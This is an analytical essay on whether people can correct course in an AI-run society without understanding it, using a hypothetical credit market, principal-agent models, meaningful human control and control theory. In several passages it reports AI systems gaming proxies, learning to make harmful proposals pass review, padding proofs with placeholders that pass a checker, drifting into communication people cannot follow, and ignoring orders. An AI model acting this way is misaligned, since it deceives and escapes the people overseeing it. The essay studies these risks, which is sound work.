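# Human understanding of the world as a condition for changing course in an AI-run society

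## What changing course requires, and where understanding comes in

To change course, a society has to notice that things are heading somewhere bad, find out why, choose a change, make it, and check that it worked. In democracies, voters, parliaments, courts and regulators share the legal right to do this. AI systems are taking on more of the lending, planning and administration that they have to steer. Some researchers doubt that this right will be much use if its holders can no longer understand how the economy and the state work. This is part of a wider worry about gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people step by step, without any seizure of power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a build-up of local decisions to delegate to AI, many of them rational.

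In an imaginary country, AI systems run the supply of credit. The lenders' models decide who gets a loan and at what rate, a supervisory model at the central bank adjusts how much capital each lender must hold, and all of these models revise their own rules many times a day. Parliament can repeal any rule by simple majority. Over two years, lending to new firms falls by a third. The capital rule may have made small loans unprofitable, in which case repealing it would help. The lenders' models may all have come to rely on some sign of reliability that young firms cannot yet show, and repeal would then change little. Or fewer new firms may deserve credit, in which case repeal would push money towards businesses that are going to fail. The members of parliament cannot tell which of these is true, or even whether the system is failing.

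### Formal and effective power

In this case, Parliament has formal power, the recognised right to decide, but lacks effective power, the ability to bring about the outcome one would choose if informed. Elsewhere, formal power may be a vote, a veto or an off-switch.

Economists drew nearly the same line some time ago. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated the right to decide from effective control over decisions, and built a model of a boss and a subordinate to show how they come apart. The boss finds out which projects are good with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. Her favourite project is worth B to her. His favourite is worth only αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Some projects would do serious harm, so a boss who knows nothing will not pick one blindly. She approves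 whatever an informed subordinate suggests, for fear of choosing something worse. Her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is what it costs her to inform herself. Set E to zero and only e·α·B remains, which is also what she would get if she had signed the right to decide over to him altogether. She still has her veto and would be foolish to use it.

Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among the things that weaken a boss's real control, and a parliament facing thousands of rules that change by the hour is both overloaded and short of time. In their model, rubber-stamping is the sensible policy, and it does little damage while α is high, which in the credit case means while the systems' objectives roughly match the public's. But both parties in the model know α from the start, whereas a parliament would have to find out whether it had dropped.

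### What each step takes

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them, through a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Earlier versions of this idea include quality management's Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle and the military's Observe-Orient-Decide-Act loop. Dividing the process into five steps (notice, diagnose, choose, act, check) makes it easier to see what people have to know at each point.

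To notice a problem, someone must know how things are turning out and have something to compare them with. This can be hard when the problem shows only in aggregate. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, cites a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges used their discretion around the same risk score in racially patterned ways. The pattern came to light only in a later econometric study. That study could show that something was wrong, but because the judges did not have to record their reasons for those choices, it gave no one a way to audit the grounds for a particular sentence.

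Diagnosing a problem requires knowing its cause. Chin and colleagues cite the ozone layer as a case in which humanity's control loop worked. People detected that CFCs (gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans) were thinning the layer, decided together to ban them and carried out the ban, and the layer has gradually recovered. If they had known only that the layer was thinning, they might have banned the wrong thing.

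To choose between options, people need to forecast what each would do, including its side effects, and judge which result people want. Chin and colleagues conclude from Conant and Ashby's 1970 Good Regulator Theorem that a decision-maker needs a good model of whatever it is trying to steer. To act, people need the authority, a means that works, and a fair idea of what else depends on what they are changing. To check the result, they need to compare it with what would have happened otherwise. If lending recovers after parliament repeals the capital rule, for example, somebody has to know whether the recovery was caused by the repeal or by a fall in interest rates.

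An off-switch helps people act, but they can't learn from it that credit has gone wrong, why it has, or what to put in its place. Even for acting, it may be weak. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. A switch is very useful where a pause causes little disruption, because people can stop the system first and diagnose the problem later, but a pause in all lending would be disruptive.

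### Outcomes, mechanisms and verification

Noticing a problem mostly requires outcome-level understanding, which is knowing how things are turning out but not why. Diagnosing the problem and choosing what to change require mechanism-level understanding, which is knowing what produces the outcomes well enough to predict what a change would do. Good results can hide a lack of mechanism-level understanding. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) retells the story of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without fail. It was detecting snow in the background, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures and none of the husky pictures. Someone who knew only the classifier's score would have had no reason to expect it to mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf.

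Outcome-level understanding also takes abilities that people may lack. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers an AI ruler whose reasoning people cannot follow and whose claim to authority rests on its record. To judge the record, citizens need a credible account of how things would have gone without the ruler. That account depends on adequate measures, and citizens lack the abilities needed to tell whether the measures are adequate. This problem is serious for something like financial stability, but much less so for hunger or eviction, which people can report without any metric. Much public policy falls between these cases and relies on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for things people care about, as reported crime is for safety. A proxy can improve while the thing it stands for gets worse.

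Verification means checking that a result is correct, which people can do without understanding why it is correct. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) starts from a collection of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, with supporting proof files, that OpenAI released in October 2026. When software has checked a proof line by line, a reader can rely on the theorem without knowing why it is true. In the credit case, an auditor could verify that every loan complied with every rule in force, and parliament still would not know why new firms aren't getting loans. Approval alone is weaker than verification. Lumbroso argues that a person who understands nothing about an AI system's output can meet any oversight rule that requires only a yes or a no.

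### Understanding of what

People who say that nobody understands AI may be referring to the inside of an AI model, the institution that uses it, or the resulting state of the world. Much of the discussion of legibility (how easily people can tell what a system or institution is doing and why) concerns the model. In *Taming AI*, a Gresham College lecture, Jones (2026) treats legibility as a condition of governing AI and looks for it in the AI system's data, reasoning and behaviour.

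The argument over course correction is mainly about the institution and the state of the world. A complete account of one lender's model would not explain what happens when ten lenders' models operate under the same capital rule. People can also understand the credit market fairly well without seeing inside the models. Zhu and colleagues follow the philosopher Emily Sullivan in holding that people can understand a phenomenon without knowing every detail of a model's computation, provided they know what its results mean and have evidence that the results describe the phenomenon. The inside of the model still matters because that evidence may sometimes have to come from there.

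Institutions also matter because people learn about public life through them. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (2026) argues that democratic society depends on institutions that make public life intelligible through roles, responsibilities and purposes that people can recognise. Two kinds of proposal are meant to protect this intelligibility. An explanation duty is a legal obligation to give reasons for a decision to those it affects, to a court or to a regulator. A human-legible institution is deliberately designed so that people can follow its rules and workings.

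### Understanding by whom

No modern country has met a standard that requires every citizen to understand how lenders allocate credit. A much lower standard requires only that some expert understand each critical system. Members of parliament would still have to find that expert, distinguish her from a confident fraud, and combine her knowledge with that of other experts.

Zhu and colleagues treat adequate understanding as dependent on the person, the subject and the purpose. A materials scientist and a community representative can each understand a new technology well enough for their own responsibilities, though neither could do the other's job. If that is right, different people can handle different steps of changing course. Borrowers and shopkeepers are often the first to notice that loans have become hard to get. Specialists have to do most of the diagnosing, and elected representatives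 need to understand the options well enough to choose between them and answer for the choice.

Changing course ultimately depends on collective understanding, which is what a society's members and institutions can together find out and act on, even if no one person knows it all. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin, 2025) explains a related notion from logic, distributed knowledge, as what the members of a group could learn if they combined their information, although none of them may know it now. Suppose a loan officer knows that her bank's model gives young firms lower scores, and an official at the central bank knows that every other lender bought the same model. Together they have the explanation parliament needs, but no one can use it until they share what they know.

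So collective understanding requires more than distributed knowledge. Zhu and colleagues define it as requiring that members be able to locate and combine each other's expertise, examine their disagreements, and renew the whole capacity as evidence changes and people leave. An archive that contains the answer is a resource for the group, but it isn't collective understanding. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that individuals must meet proper standards in the work they do themselves and keep checking that the sources they use for the rest are reliable.

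### Why the ability to change course matters

People may need to change course because AI systems break. A more important reason, which applies even when the systems do what they were set up to do, is that the people who set the goals may have had the wrong values or plans, and they need some way to find out. Chin and colleagues' account of control therefore covers resetting goals as well as reaching them, and they list the inability to change goals among the ways of losing control.

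A plan based on a mistake about the world tends to produce visibly bad results, but one based on a mistaken value may produce results that look like success if the system serves that value well. The accounts of slave-owning societies, for example, often looked healthy. People discover mistaken values by arguing, hearing from those who are harmed, and seeing that things could be otherwise, all of which require some grasp of how the present arrangement works and whom it harms. Zhu and colleagues call this use of understanding reflective agency. They think it would remain even if AI produced and checked results more reliably than people could, because learning about the alternatives can change what people want. Well-informed people can still choose badly, and some changes of mind are for the worse, but people who cannot see the alternatives will have a hard time discovering that they have made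 a bad choice.

### Meaningful human control

The nearest established concept is meaningful human control. It comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control over lethal force, although nobody had worked out in detail what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to fill the gap by adapting a theory of moral responsibility from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Being "in the loop" is not enough on their account, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop. They set two necessary conditions:

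- Tracking: the system's behaviour must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, so that if the reasons or the facts were different, the behaviour would differ to match.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

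They describe a case in which tracing fails even though everyone means well. The programmers of a weapon know its limits exactly but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. No single person both understands the weapon's limits and feels answerable for its use. A financial regulator and the engineers behind a supervisory model could easily end up in the same position.

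Tracking can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on a distinction between proximal reasons, such as the intention to send this draft now, and the more distant reasons behind them. A system can follow the proximal reasons perfectly while no longer responding to the distant ones. For example, lending models could obey every statute while depriving new firms of credit.

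The tracing condition leaves open how much the person must understand. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks whether knowing how a system typically behaves is enough or expert knowledge of its inner logic is needed, and reports that the framework is deliberately vague so that designers can adapt it to different settings. This vagueness is a problem for course correction, because familiarity with typical behaviour is outcome-level understanding, which gives a parliament little help in predicting what a repeal would do.

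The framework takes a broad view of what a system is. Kozlovski notes that for a self-driving car, the system includes the traffic environment and the legal and political arrangements around it. Even so, one suitably placed person can satisfy the tracing condition for each system. Ten lending models, each with a competent engineer who understands it, could together produce a credit shortage that none of the ten engineers can explain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that a system may be under meaningful control and pursue bad goals, and neither of their conditions gives people a way to find out that the goals were bad.

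## The case that power without understanding is empty

A parliament that cannot tell why lending has fallen still has every vote it had before. Some writers on AI think people could end up in this position across the whole of society, and that the rights they keep would then be worth very little. An early version comes from Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, a post about how AI could go wrong slowly as well as suddenly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a longer case covering the economy, culture and the state. Neither work lays out the point about understanding step by step. Pieced together from these and a few shorter works, the argument runs roughly as follows:

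1. Changing course by anything better than luck requires some way of telling which changes would help. (Conceptual.)
2. Companies and governments will hand AI systems more and more of the work of running the economy, the law and public administration. (Empirical.)
3. People will then be unable to follow how these things work, and the measures they use to judge results will drift away from what they care about. (Empirical.)
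4. People who cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one can only accept everything, refuse everything or choose blindly. (Conceptual.)
5. Accepting everything gives people what they want only as far as the systems' aims match theirs (conceptual), and people will be unable to check whether they do (empirical).
6. Refusing everything will cost too much, because people will depend on the systems for food, power and pay. (Empirical.)

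The conclusion is that people will have formal power without effective power.

The argument's conceptual steps are hard to deny, but they leave open how much people need to understand. A shopper can tell which of two bakeries is better without knowing how to bake. Whether voters can judge two credit policies in the same way is an empirical question, as is most of what the argument depends on.

### How people would lose track

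Christiano begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different pitches and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice can't rely on trial and error, because no quick test shows whether her election would bring about the kind of society Bob wants. They have to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to make persuading Bob much easier while doing less to help him think.

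He expects the same gap to appear in institutions, which already favour what they can measure. A police force can reduce complaints and raise people's reported sense of security by preventing crime, but also by hiding its failures and pressuring people not to complain. A powerful enough search for ways to improve the figures will find these methods too. Investors might own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to do some good with the money, while their advisers manipulate them into believing they have done so. Lawmakers might get bills designed to look as if they solve problems, and in time the easiest way to achieve that may be to hide the problems from the public.

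For a while, people could keep up by spotting bad proxies, replacing them and banning the worst abuses. Christiano thinks this work will eventually become too complicated for human reasoning and will have to be done by trial and error, aimed at another measurable target. In the credit case, parliament might commission a system to check whether the lenders' scores still reflect who will repay. Parliament would then need some statistic for judging the checker, which would raise the same problem.

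Christiano doubts that there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Many people would vaguely sense a problem but fail to diagnose it. There might be strong populist pressure for reform, but he thinks the reforms generally "won't be well-directed". Better-informed people would disagree in good faith about whether anything was wrong, because incomes really would be rising for a time and the harm would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

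Kulveit and colleagues give an example of how a reform aimed at a real problem can go wrong. Suppose AI takes over most paid work, and voters get the state to share out the income from AI. That would relieve poverty, but citizens would then depend on the state's payments, and the state would no longer need their taxes, which would weaken one of the main pressures on it to listen to them. Someone who knew only that wages had collapsed would have little reason to expect this side effect.

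### Laws and markets that people cannot follow

Kulveit and colleagues describe a state in which the forms of democracy survive but very little depends on them. Politicians still make decisions, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Oversight boards still meet. A citizen or a committee can question a human official, but an AI system's process may be too complex for people to review, or they may need more AI to review it. This state could look excellent on the surface, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services.

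In the more extreme version of the scenario, financial markets move too fast for people to take part, and the economy becomes too complex for them to regulate. AI systems draft and interpret the law in a form that suits machines, and people can't find out which rules apply to them without an AI system's help. There may be no person who knows what the law requires. Most people today already need a lawyer to tell them that, but the lawyer does know, and other lawyers can argue with her.

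These are scenarios, and Kulveit and colleagues don't measure how far any country has moved towards them. They suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. They also admit that many of the systems they discuss have no outside reference point for measuring how well those systems serve people.

Giving a person the final decision may not help. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses the word "algocracy" for government organised around algorithms, and compares several ways of running tax enforcement. In one, an algorithm picks people to audit only when an official asks it to. In another, the system continuously sorts through records and issues recommendations, arrest warrants or court summonses, and officials choose whether to carry them out. Officials have the final say in both. But some systems rely on factors too complex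 to explain in ordinary language, and Danaher points out that officials would then be badly placed to second-guess the result.

Two recent trends could make such explanations harder to get. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, describe them in the journal *Science*, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*. As AI systems design and refine other AI systems, people may still see the results but become less able to explain what produces them. And AI agents that deal mainly with each other may drift away from language and reasoning that people can follow. The lenders' models and the central bank's model could come to coordinate in this way without anyone planning it. But Horvitz and West also think that partial understanding is useful, especially for catching risks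 early, which is a milder position than saying that power without understanding is empty. They also worry that people may gradually stop wanting to understand and guide AI.

How much people can understand about a system also depends on what they already know. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small neural network on modular arithmetic (the kind used for clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2) and then worked out how it got its answers. It had learned to turn addition into rotation around a circle, using mathematics that nobody had taught it. The researchers could recognise this only because they already knew that mathematics. Park also describes a failed attempt to use an automated system to rewrite a difficult proof in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. Lean's libraries lacked some of the necessary theory,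 and the system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the check but proved nothing. So even verification can depend on people who know the subject well enough to see what the software has checked.

Park concludes that nobody can govern a system that nobody understands, but his examples support a narrower claim, that some systems need experts to read or check them. His essay is also a plea for more funding for American mathematics, and its evidence that expertise is shrinking is largely budget disputes and universities admitting fewer doctoral students. The essay is stronger on how dependence begins. A system that advises on financial risk or infrastructure may be right so often that an institution can no longer do without it, even though nobody there can say what it was optimising or what evidence it left out.

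### What an uninformed right to decide is worth

Suppose people do lose track in these ways. Aghion and Tirole's model of the boss and the subordinate helps to show what happens to the value of their rights. A boss who keeps the right to decide expects E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E), where E and e are her chance and his of being informed, and α is the share of B that she gets from his favourite project. If she gives the right away, he picks his favourite whenever he is informed, and she gets her favourite only when she is informed and he isn't. Her payoff is then

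e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B − g(E)

The difference between the two is what the right is worth to her, provided that both of them put in the same effort either way:

E·e·(1 − α)·B

So the right to decide matters only when the boss and the subordinate are both informed and disagree. If B = 100, e = 0.9 and the boss has an even chance of being informed, the right is worth 9 to her when their interests agree closely (α = 0.8) and 36 when they don't (α = 0.2). A boss with no chance of being informed gets nothing from the right in either case, and her payoff drops from 72 to 18 as α falls. The right would be most valuable to her when the subordinate's aims have moved away from hers, which is also when she loses most by being uninformed.

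Aghion and Tirole add that a boss who keeps the right to decide may learn less from her subordinate when their interests differ enough, because he fears that she will use what he tells her to overrule him. A bank that expects parliament to ban its most profitable loans has the same reason to keep quiet about how it makes them. Information can also arrive too late, as it does for the company directors Aghion and Tirole mention, who get involved only when the annual report reaches them and usually have to approve it because there is no time left to investigate.

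A veto over a series of proposals illustrates the same point with simpler numbers. Suppose an AI system makes 100 proposals to a public authority, of which 95 would each produce a gain of 10 and 5 would each produce a loss of 100. Rejecting a proposal leaves things as they were.

| What the authority does | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 95 × 10 − 5 × 100 | 450 |
| Rejects all the bad proposals and none of the good | 95 × 10 | 950 |
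| Catches 60% of the bad and wrongly rejects 5% of the good | 90.25 × 10 − 2 × 100 | 702.5 |
| Rejects 30% at random | 0.7 × 450 | 315 |

An authority that can't tell good proposals from bad ones does best by approving all of them. Its veto is useless to it, and vetoing some proposals to look vigilant makes things worse.

Effective power comes in degrees in this example, and people who understand a little can have quite a lot of it. The imperfect reviewer in the table misses two of the five bad proposals and rejects some good ones, but still adds about half as much as a perfect reviewer would. In general, catching a share c of the bad proposals adds 500c, and rejecting a share f of the good ones subtracts 950f. So reviewing helps when the reviewer is at least about twice as likely to reject a bad proposal as a good one.

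But the calculation assumes that the proposals stay the same however the reviewer behaves. If developers train the system on whether its proposals are approved, it may learn to make bad ones look good, as we would expect from Christiano's account of proxies. A reviewer who once caught 60% of the bad proposals might end up catching only 5%, while still rejecting 5% of the good ones. The total would then be 427.5, slightly worse than with no reviewer.

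### Stopping without understanding

The uninformed veto is worthless in this example because the proposals are good on average. If 10 of the 100 are bad, approving everything yields 90 × 10 − 10 × 100 = −100. An authority that blindly refuses everything ends up at zero, which is 100 better. With these gains and losses, refusing everything becomes the better policy once more than one proposal in eleven is bad. The boss in Aghion and Tirole's model never faces this choice, because they assume that α is above zero, so the subordinate's favourite project is worth having on average.

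So power without understanding is not always worthless. People who know only that a system is doing more harm than good can gain by stopping it. But knowing this takes outcome-level understanding, which may be hard to get. If one proposal in twenty is bad, a run of 20 will contain no bad ones more than a third of the time. If one in ten is bad, this will still happen about one time in eight. An authority that had seen 20 good proposals in a row couldn't safely conclude that the rate was one in twenty rather than one in ten, and it would know even less if the harm took years to appear.

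A blind stop also recovers only part of what people have lost. In the batch that contains 10 bad proposals, the imperfect reviewer from the table would let through most of the good ones, catch six of the bad ones, and finish at 455.

The larger difficulty is switching off a system that is already in use, because this interrupts the work it does, while refusing a new proposal leaves things as they were. An electricity grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, so something must take over as soon as the system running it stops. Shops hold only a few days' stock of fresh food, so if the software that orders and routes deliveries goes down, people have to do that work another way or the shelves empty. Many households can't miss a month's pay, so wages must still go out if a payroll system is switched off.

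Suppose that people would lose 2,000 by going without the system for one round, the time it takes to make 100 proposals. They are then better off keeping it on until at least 28 of every 100 proposals are bad. Below that level, they could know for certain that the system was harming them and still be right to leave it on. They would do better to switch it off for one round and replace it with something that did no harm. If the old system was losing them 100 a round, they would recover the 2,000 after about 20 rounds. But to build the replacement, they would have to know what the old system did and what had been wrong with it.

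Stopping can also become harder over time. Kulveit and colleagues argue that once people expect AI to take over a task, firms and workers stop investing in the skills it requires, well before AI can do all of it. If they are right, fewer people each year will be able to do these tasks without AI. Christiano thinks that withstanding a widespread failure of automated systems would take a large, deliberate effort to reduce dependence on them, which might be very expensive. He adds that if people get good at dealing with small failures, they may see no medium-sized failures to warn them of a large one.

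Engineers can often make stopping a system less disruptive. They can return to an earlier version of the software, switch off one region at a time, or keep staff who practise running the service manually. Stock exchanges already halt trading for short periods when prices fall very fast. Returning to an earlier version works well when the fault is recent, but less well when the system has been drifting for years and everything around it has adapted. Whether a stop is usable therefore depends on the system and on the alternatives people prepared beforehand. The claim that people will be unable to tolerate a stop is most convincing for services like electricity and payments, and much less so for a system that screens job applications, since an employer can put off hiring for a month.

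In a more extreme case, Christiano imagines military leaders giving an order and finding that the automated forces ignore it. Those leaders may fully understand the situation, but they have lost any means of acting on what they know, and better explanations wouldn't restore it.

### If the systems serve people well

Approving everything does little harm when α is close to 1. One could therefore reply that the main task is to build AI systems whose goals match people's, and that understanding matters only if this fails. Christiano's argument is conditional in roughly this way. He presents his scenarios as the most important problems people will face if they fail to solve intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their users intend.

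Kulveit and colleagues argue that getting every AI system to do what its own user asks would not be enough, because societies could still drift away from what people want. In their view, economies and states have served people fairly well largely because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. In the United States, labour receives roughly 60% of GDP and consumer spending makes up around 70%, so most of the economy is people producing things for other people. If AI does most of the work, the economy's connection to people weakens.

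If Kulveit and colleagues are right, α can be low for a whole society even when it is high for every AI system in it. The argument depends partly on this point. Someone who expects well-aligned AI systems to warn people about the drift, and people to act on the warning, will worry much less about it than Kulveit and colleagues do.

Even when α is high, people can also get a good outcome without having power over it. A patient whose doctor always prescribes what he would have chosen gets the right medicine, but he has power over his treatment only if the prescription would change when his wishes did. This requirement is close to the tracking condition for meaningful human control. Parliament may never find out whether the lending models would respond to a different request unless it sometimes makes one.

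Danaher raises an objection that would hold even if the outcomes were excellent and responded to what people wanted. It concerns legitimacy, which a public decision needs in order to bind people rightfully. On one view, a procedure is legitimate if it produces good results. On another, it must also, or instead, treat people properly, for instance by letting those it affects follow what is going on and contribute. Danaher thinks both matter, so on his account a court is open to criticism if it gets more accurate verdicts by treating witnesses cruelly, or if it treats everybody with respect but keeps reaching terrible decisions.

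Danaher builds on an argument by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by those who know best. If good outcomes make decisions legitimate, and some group is better at identifying good outcomes, then decisions look more legitimate when that group has the authority. Danaher replaces the group with algorithms. The better they perform, the stronger the reason for handing decisions to them, even though people will then participate less in those decisions and understand them less. He thinks resisting such systems would be morally undesirable because they can have real advantages, but he also finds it hard to see how society could accommodate them satisfactorily.

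This argument won't persuade someone who cares only about results. Others will have to weigh the chance to follow and take part in a decision against benefits such as fewer wrongful arrests. Danaher's argument is about whether a government has the right to rule people who can't follow its decisions, but such a government might still respond to their votes.

### Whether understanding would be enough

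According to this argument, what people lack is understanding, but Kulveit and colleagues give at least as much weight to leverage in their own diagnosis. Workers can strike, taxpayers can refuse to cooperate, and soldiers and police can decline to carry out an order. Governments have had to take these possibilities into account, and AI could remove the need to. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. People in such a state may know where the money comes from and who gets it, but they have a problem because the government can manage without them.

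If people lost both leverage and understanding, regaining understanding might not restore their power. It would still help them see what they had lost, and perhaps organise while that could still work. But someone could consistently accept everything Kulveit and colleagues say about leverage and think that efforts to keep the world understandable address the wrong problem.

The word "empty" may also go too far, because those who hold formal power can use it to gain understanding. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss chooses how much to learn. A parliament that doesn't understand the credit market can demand the lenders' data, hire its own analysts or make lenders revise their rules once a month instead of many times a day. The authority in the example could use even its uninformed veto this way, by refusing every proposal until the system's operators let it inspect proposals properly. If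 that turned it into the imperfect reviewer, its total on each later batch of 100 would rise from 450 to 702.5. Kulveit and colleagues include a requirement for understandable AI among their possible remedies, though they expect companies to look for ways around costly rules.

Whether formal power is empty then depends on g(E), the difficulty of becoming informed. If it stays moderate, people can use their formal power to regain understanding. Those who consider such power empty expect the difficulty to rise as systems become faster, more complex and more closely connected, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the process may undermine the usual means of correcting course before people recognise the harm. Park gives a further reason to act early. Training a mathematician takes years, under teachers who learned the subject in the same way, so a country that waits for a serious failure before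 looking for people who can explain it may find nobody left to train them.

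## The case that societies steer without understanding the whole

Nobody understands the whole of today's economy. No minister or professor could explain in detail how a large city gets its food each day, and even Christiano, who worries about AI, has remarked that most people already don't understand most things. Yet countries with markets and elections have banned leaded petrol, brought down high inflation and built pension systems. If societies have often changed course without understanding the whole, they might also do so in an AI-run economy.

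### Prices, elections and small repairs

Much of what people need to know to run an economy concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no central authority could collect this knowledge as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together things whose differences may matter. He concluded that the people who have the knowledge should make the decisions. They also need to fit their plans to everyone else's, which Hayek thought they could do by watching prices.

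Hayek's example was tin. Suppose someone finds a new use for it, or a source of supply disappears. Either way, the price goes up. Firms that use tin cut back or switch to substitutes, the substitutes become more expensive, and people use less of those too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, although perhaps only a handful know what happened. Hayek compared them to an engineer watching a few dials. He thought much the same was true of language and most of culture, where people constantly use rules whose meaning they don't understand.

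Hayek found it very significant that users of tin needn't know why it has become scarce. They should use less of it whatever the cause. But a government deciding whether to subsidise new mines does need to know the cause, and a parliament deciding whether to repeal a capital rule needs the same kind of knowledge. People can use prices to adapt to a change within the existing rules, but they can't tell from prices alone which rule to change.

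Popper (1988), in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, made a similar case about politics. He wanted to ask how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed, instead of who should rule, as thinkers since Plato had asked. His answer was a constitution that lets a majority vote the government out. Voters need no special insight into government for this. In Popper's view, having felt the effects of a government's term gives them at least some qualification to judge it. He admitted that they often judge wrongly and claimed only that nobody had invented a better procedure.

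The procedure does require voters to know whom to blame. Popper opposed proportional representation partly because it leads to coalitions, in which no party is clearly responsible for what the government did. He also complained that civil servants are hard, if not impossible, to hold accountable. AI systems that ran credit or welfare would be hard to hold accountable in much the same way. Voters could throw out a government over the fall in lending and find the same models still deciding who got loans under the next one.

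Between elections, officials have to make policy without a full analysis. Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, imagined an official trying to deal with inflation by the textbook method. He would have to rank every value at stake, list every possible policy, including the abolition of markets, and work out which best served those values. A real official aims to keep prices level, considers one or two other goals such as full employment, and compares a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. Then he looks at the results and tries again. As *Assessing incrementalism* explains, Lindblom thought officials could safely simplify like this because every important interest has a watchdog who will object if officials neglect it.

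Small steps are a sensible way to deal with ignorance, because an official who makes a small change can learn from the result and reverse it. But some interests have no organisation to defend them. People who would have started a firm if they had got a loan, unlike established firms that lose their credit, have no trade association to complain to, and may not realise that many others are in the same position. Small steps can also add up, as they would in gradual disempowerment, until people depend on AI in a way they would never have agreed to all at once.

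### Control by feedback

Engineers use a more exact form of trial and error called feedback control. A controller measures the gap between a result and a target and acts to reduce it. A thermostat contains no description of the room, yet it can keep the room warm whether the cold comes from the weather, an open window or a crowd of people leaving.

Suppose a regulator wants to bring lending to new firms back up to a target, and can do so by loosening the capital rule. Lending, x, depends on how far she has loosened the rule, u, and on everything else, d, which stays constant for now:

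x = b·u + d

She knows neither b nor d. Each quarter, she loosens the rule further by g times the remaining shortfall. The shortfall then changes as follows:

next quarter's shortfall = (1 − b·g) × this quarter's shortfall

The shortfall shrinks as long as b·g is between 0 and 2. If b·g is 0.5, a shortfall of 30 falls to 15, then 7.5, then 3.75. The regulator has to know that loosening the rule raises lending and roughly how strong the effect could be, but not why lending fell or how banks choose their customers.

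Delay limits how strongly she can react. If her figures are one quarter old, b·g has to stay below 1. If they are ten quarters old, it has to stay below about 0.15, so she can correct only a small part of the shortfall at a time. If she reacts more strongly than that, she will keep correcting for shortfalls that no longer exist, and lending will swing more and more widely.

The imaginary country's credit shortage had three possible causes, and her method's results differ greatly depending on the real one. If the capital rule had made small loans unprofitable, her method works. If the lenders' models all rely on a sign of reliability that young firms lack, loosening the rule has almost no effect, so b is close to zero. She may then keep loosening it until the banks have too little capital to survive a bad year. If fewer new firms deserve credit, she can reach her target only if the banks make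 bad loans.

In this last case, the lending figures would look as good as if the policy were working. Unpaid loans would eventually show the difference, but perhaps only years later. Someone who knew how the lenders chose their customers could have warned her at the start.

### What the theorems about regulators prove

Two results from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, seem to limit how far people can get without understanding. Under W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator needs enough different responses to deal with the different things that can go wrong. Suppose there are 12 kinds of disturbance and, for any given response, each leads to a different outcome. A regulator with 3 responses then can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 12 ÷ 3 = 4. To get the same outcome every time, it needs 12 responses.

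This law limits what a regulator can do, however much it understands. A parliament that can only keep or repeal a rule has two responses to a credit market that can go wrong in dozens of ways, and that is too few even if every member is an expert on banking. It can get more responses by delegating to a body that can act in more ways, which is one reason it might hand the work to AI systems.

The other result seems to bear directly on understanding, but it is much narrower than the title of its paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), which has become a slogan. Chin and colleagues rely on the theorem when they say that decision-makers need a good model of what they are steering.

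Their theorem concerns a system that enters various states with fixed probabilities and a regulator that responds to each state. The state and the response together fix the outcome, z. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs. If a regulator sometimes meets the same state with different responses that lead to different outcomes, it could make outcomes more predictable by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. So if a regulator has made outcomes as predictable as possible, all its responses to a given state must lead to the same outcome, and it could drop all but one without doing worse. The simplest successful regulator therefore has exactly one response to each state. Conant and Ashby call this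 a model of the system.

By that standard, the rule "heating on when it's cold outside, off when it's warm" can be a model. It has one response for each kind of weather and might keep a room comfortable, but it doesn't describe how heat passes through walls. Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that other regulators may be just as successful without being models, though they call these unnecessarily complex.

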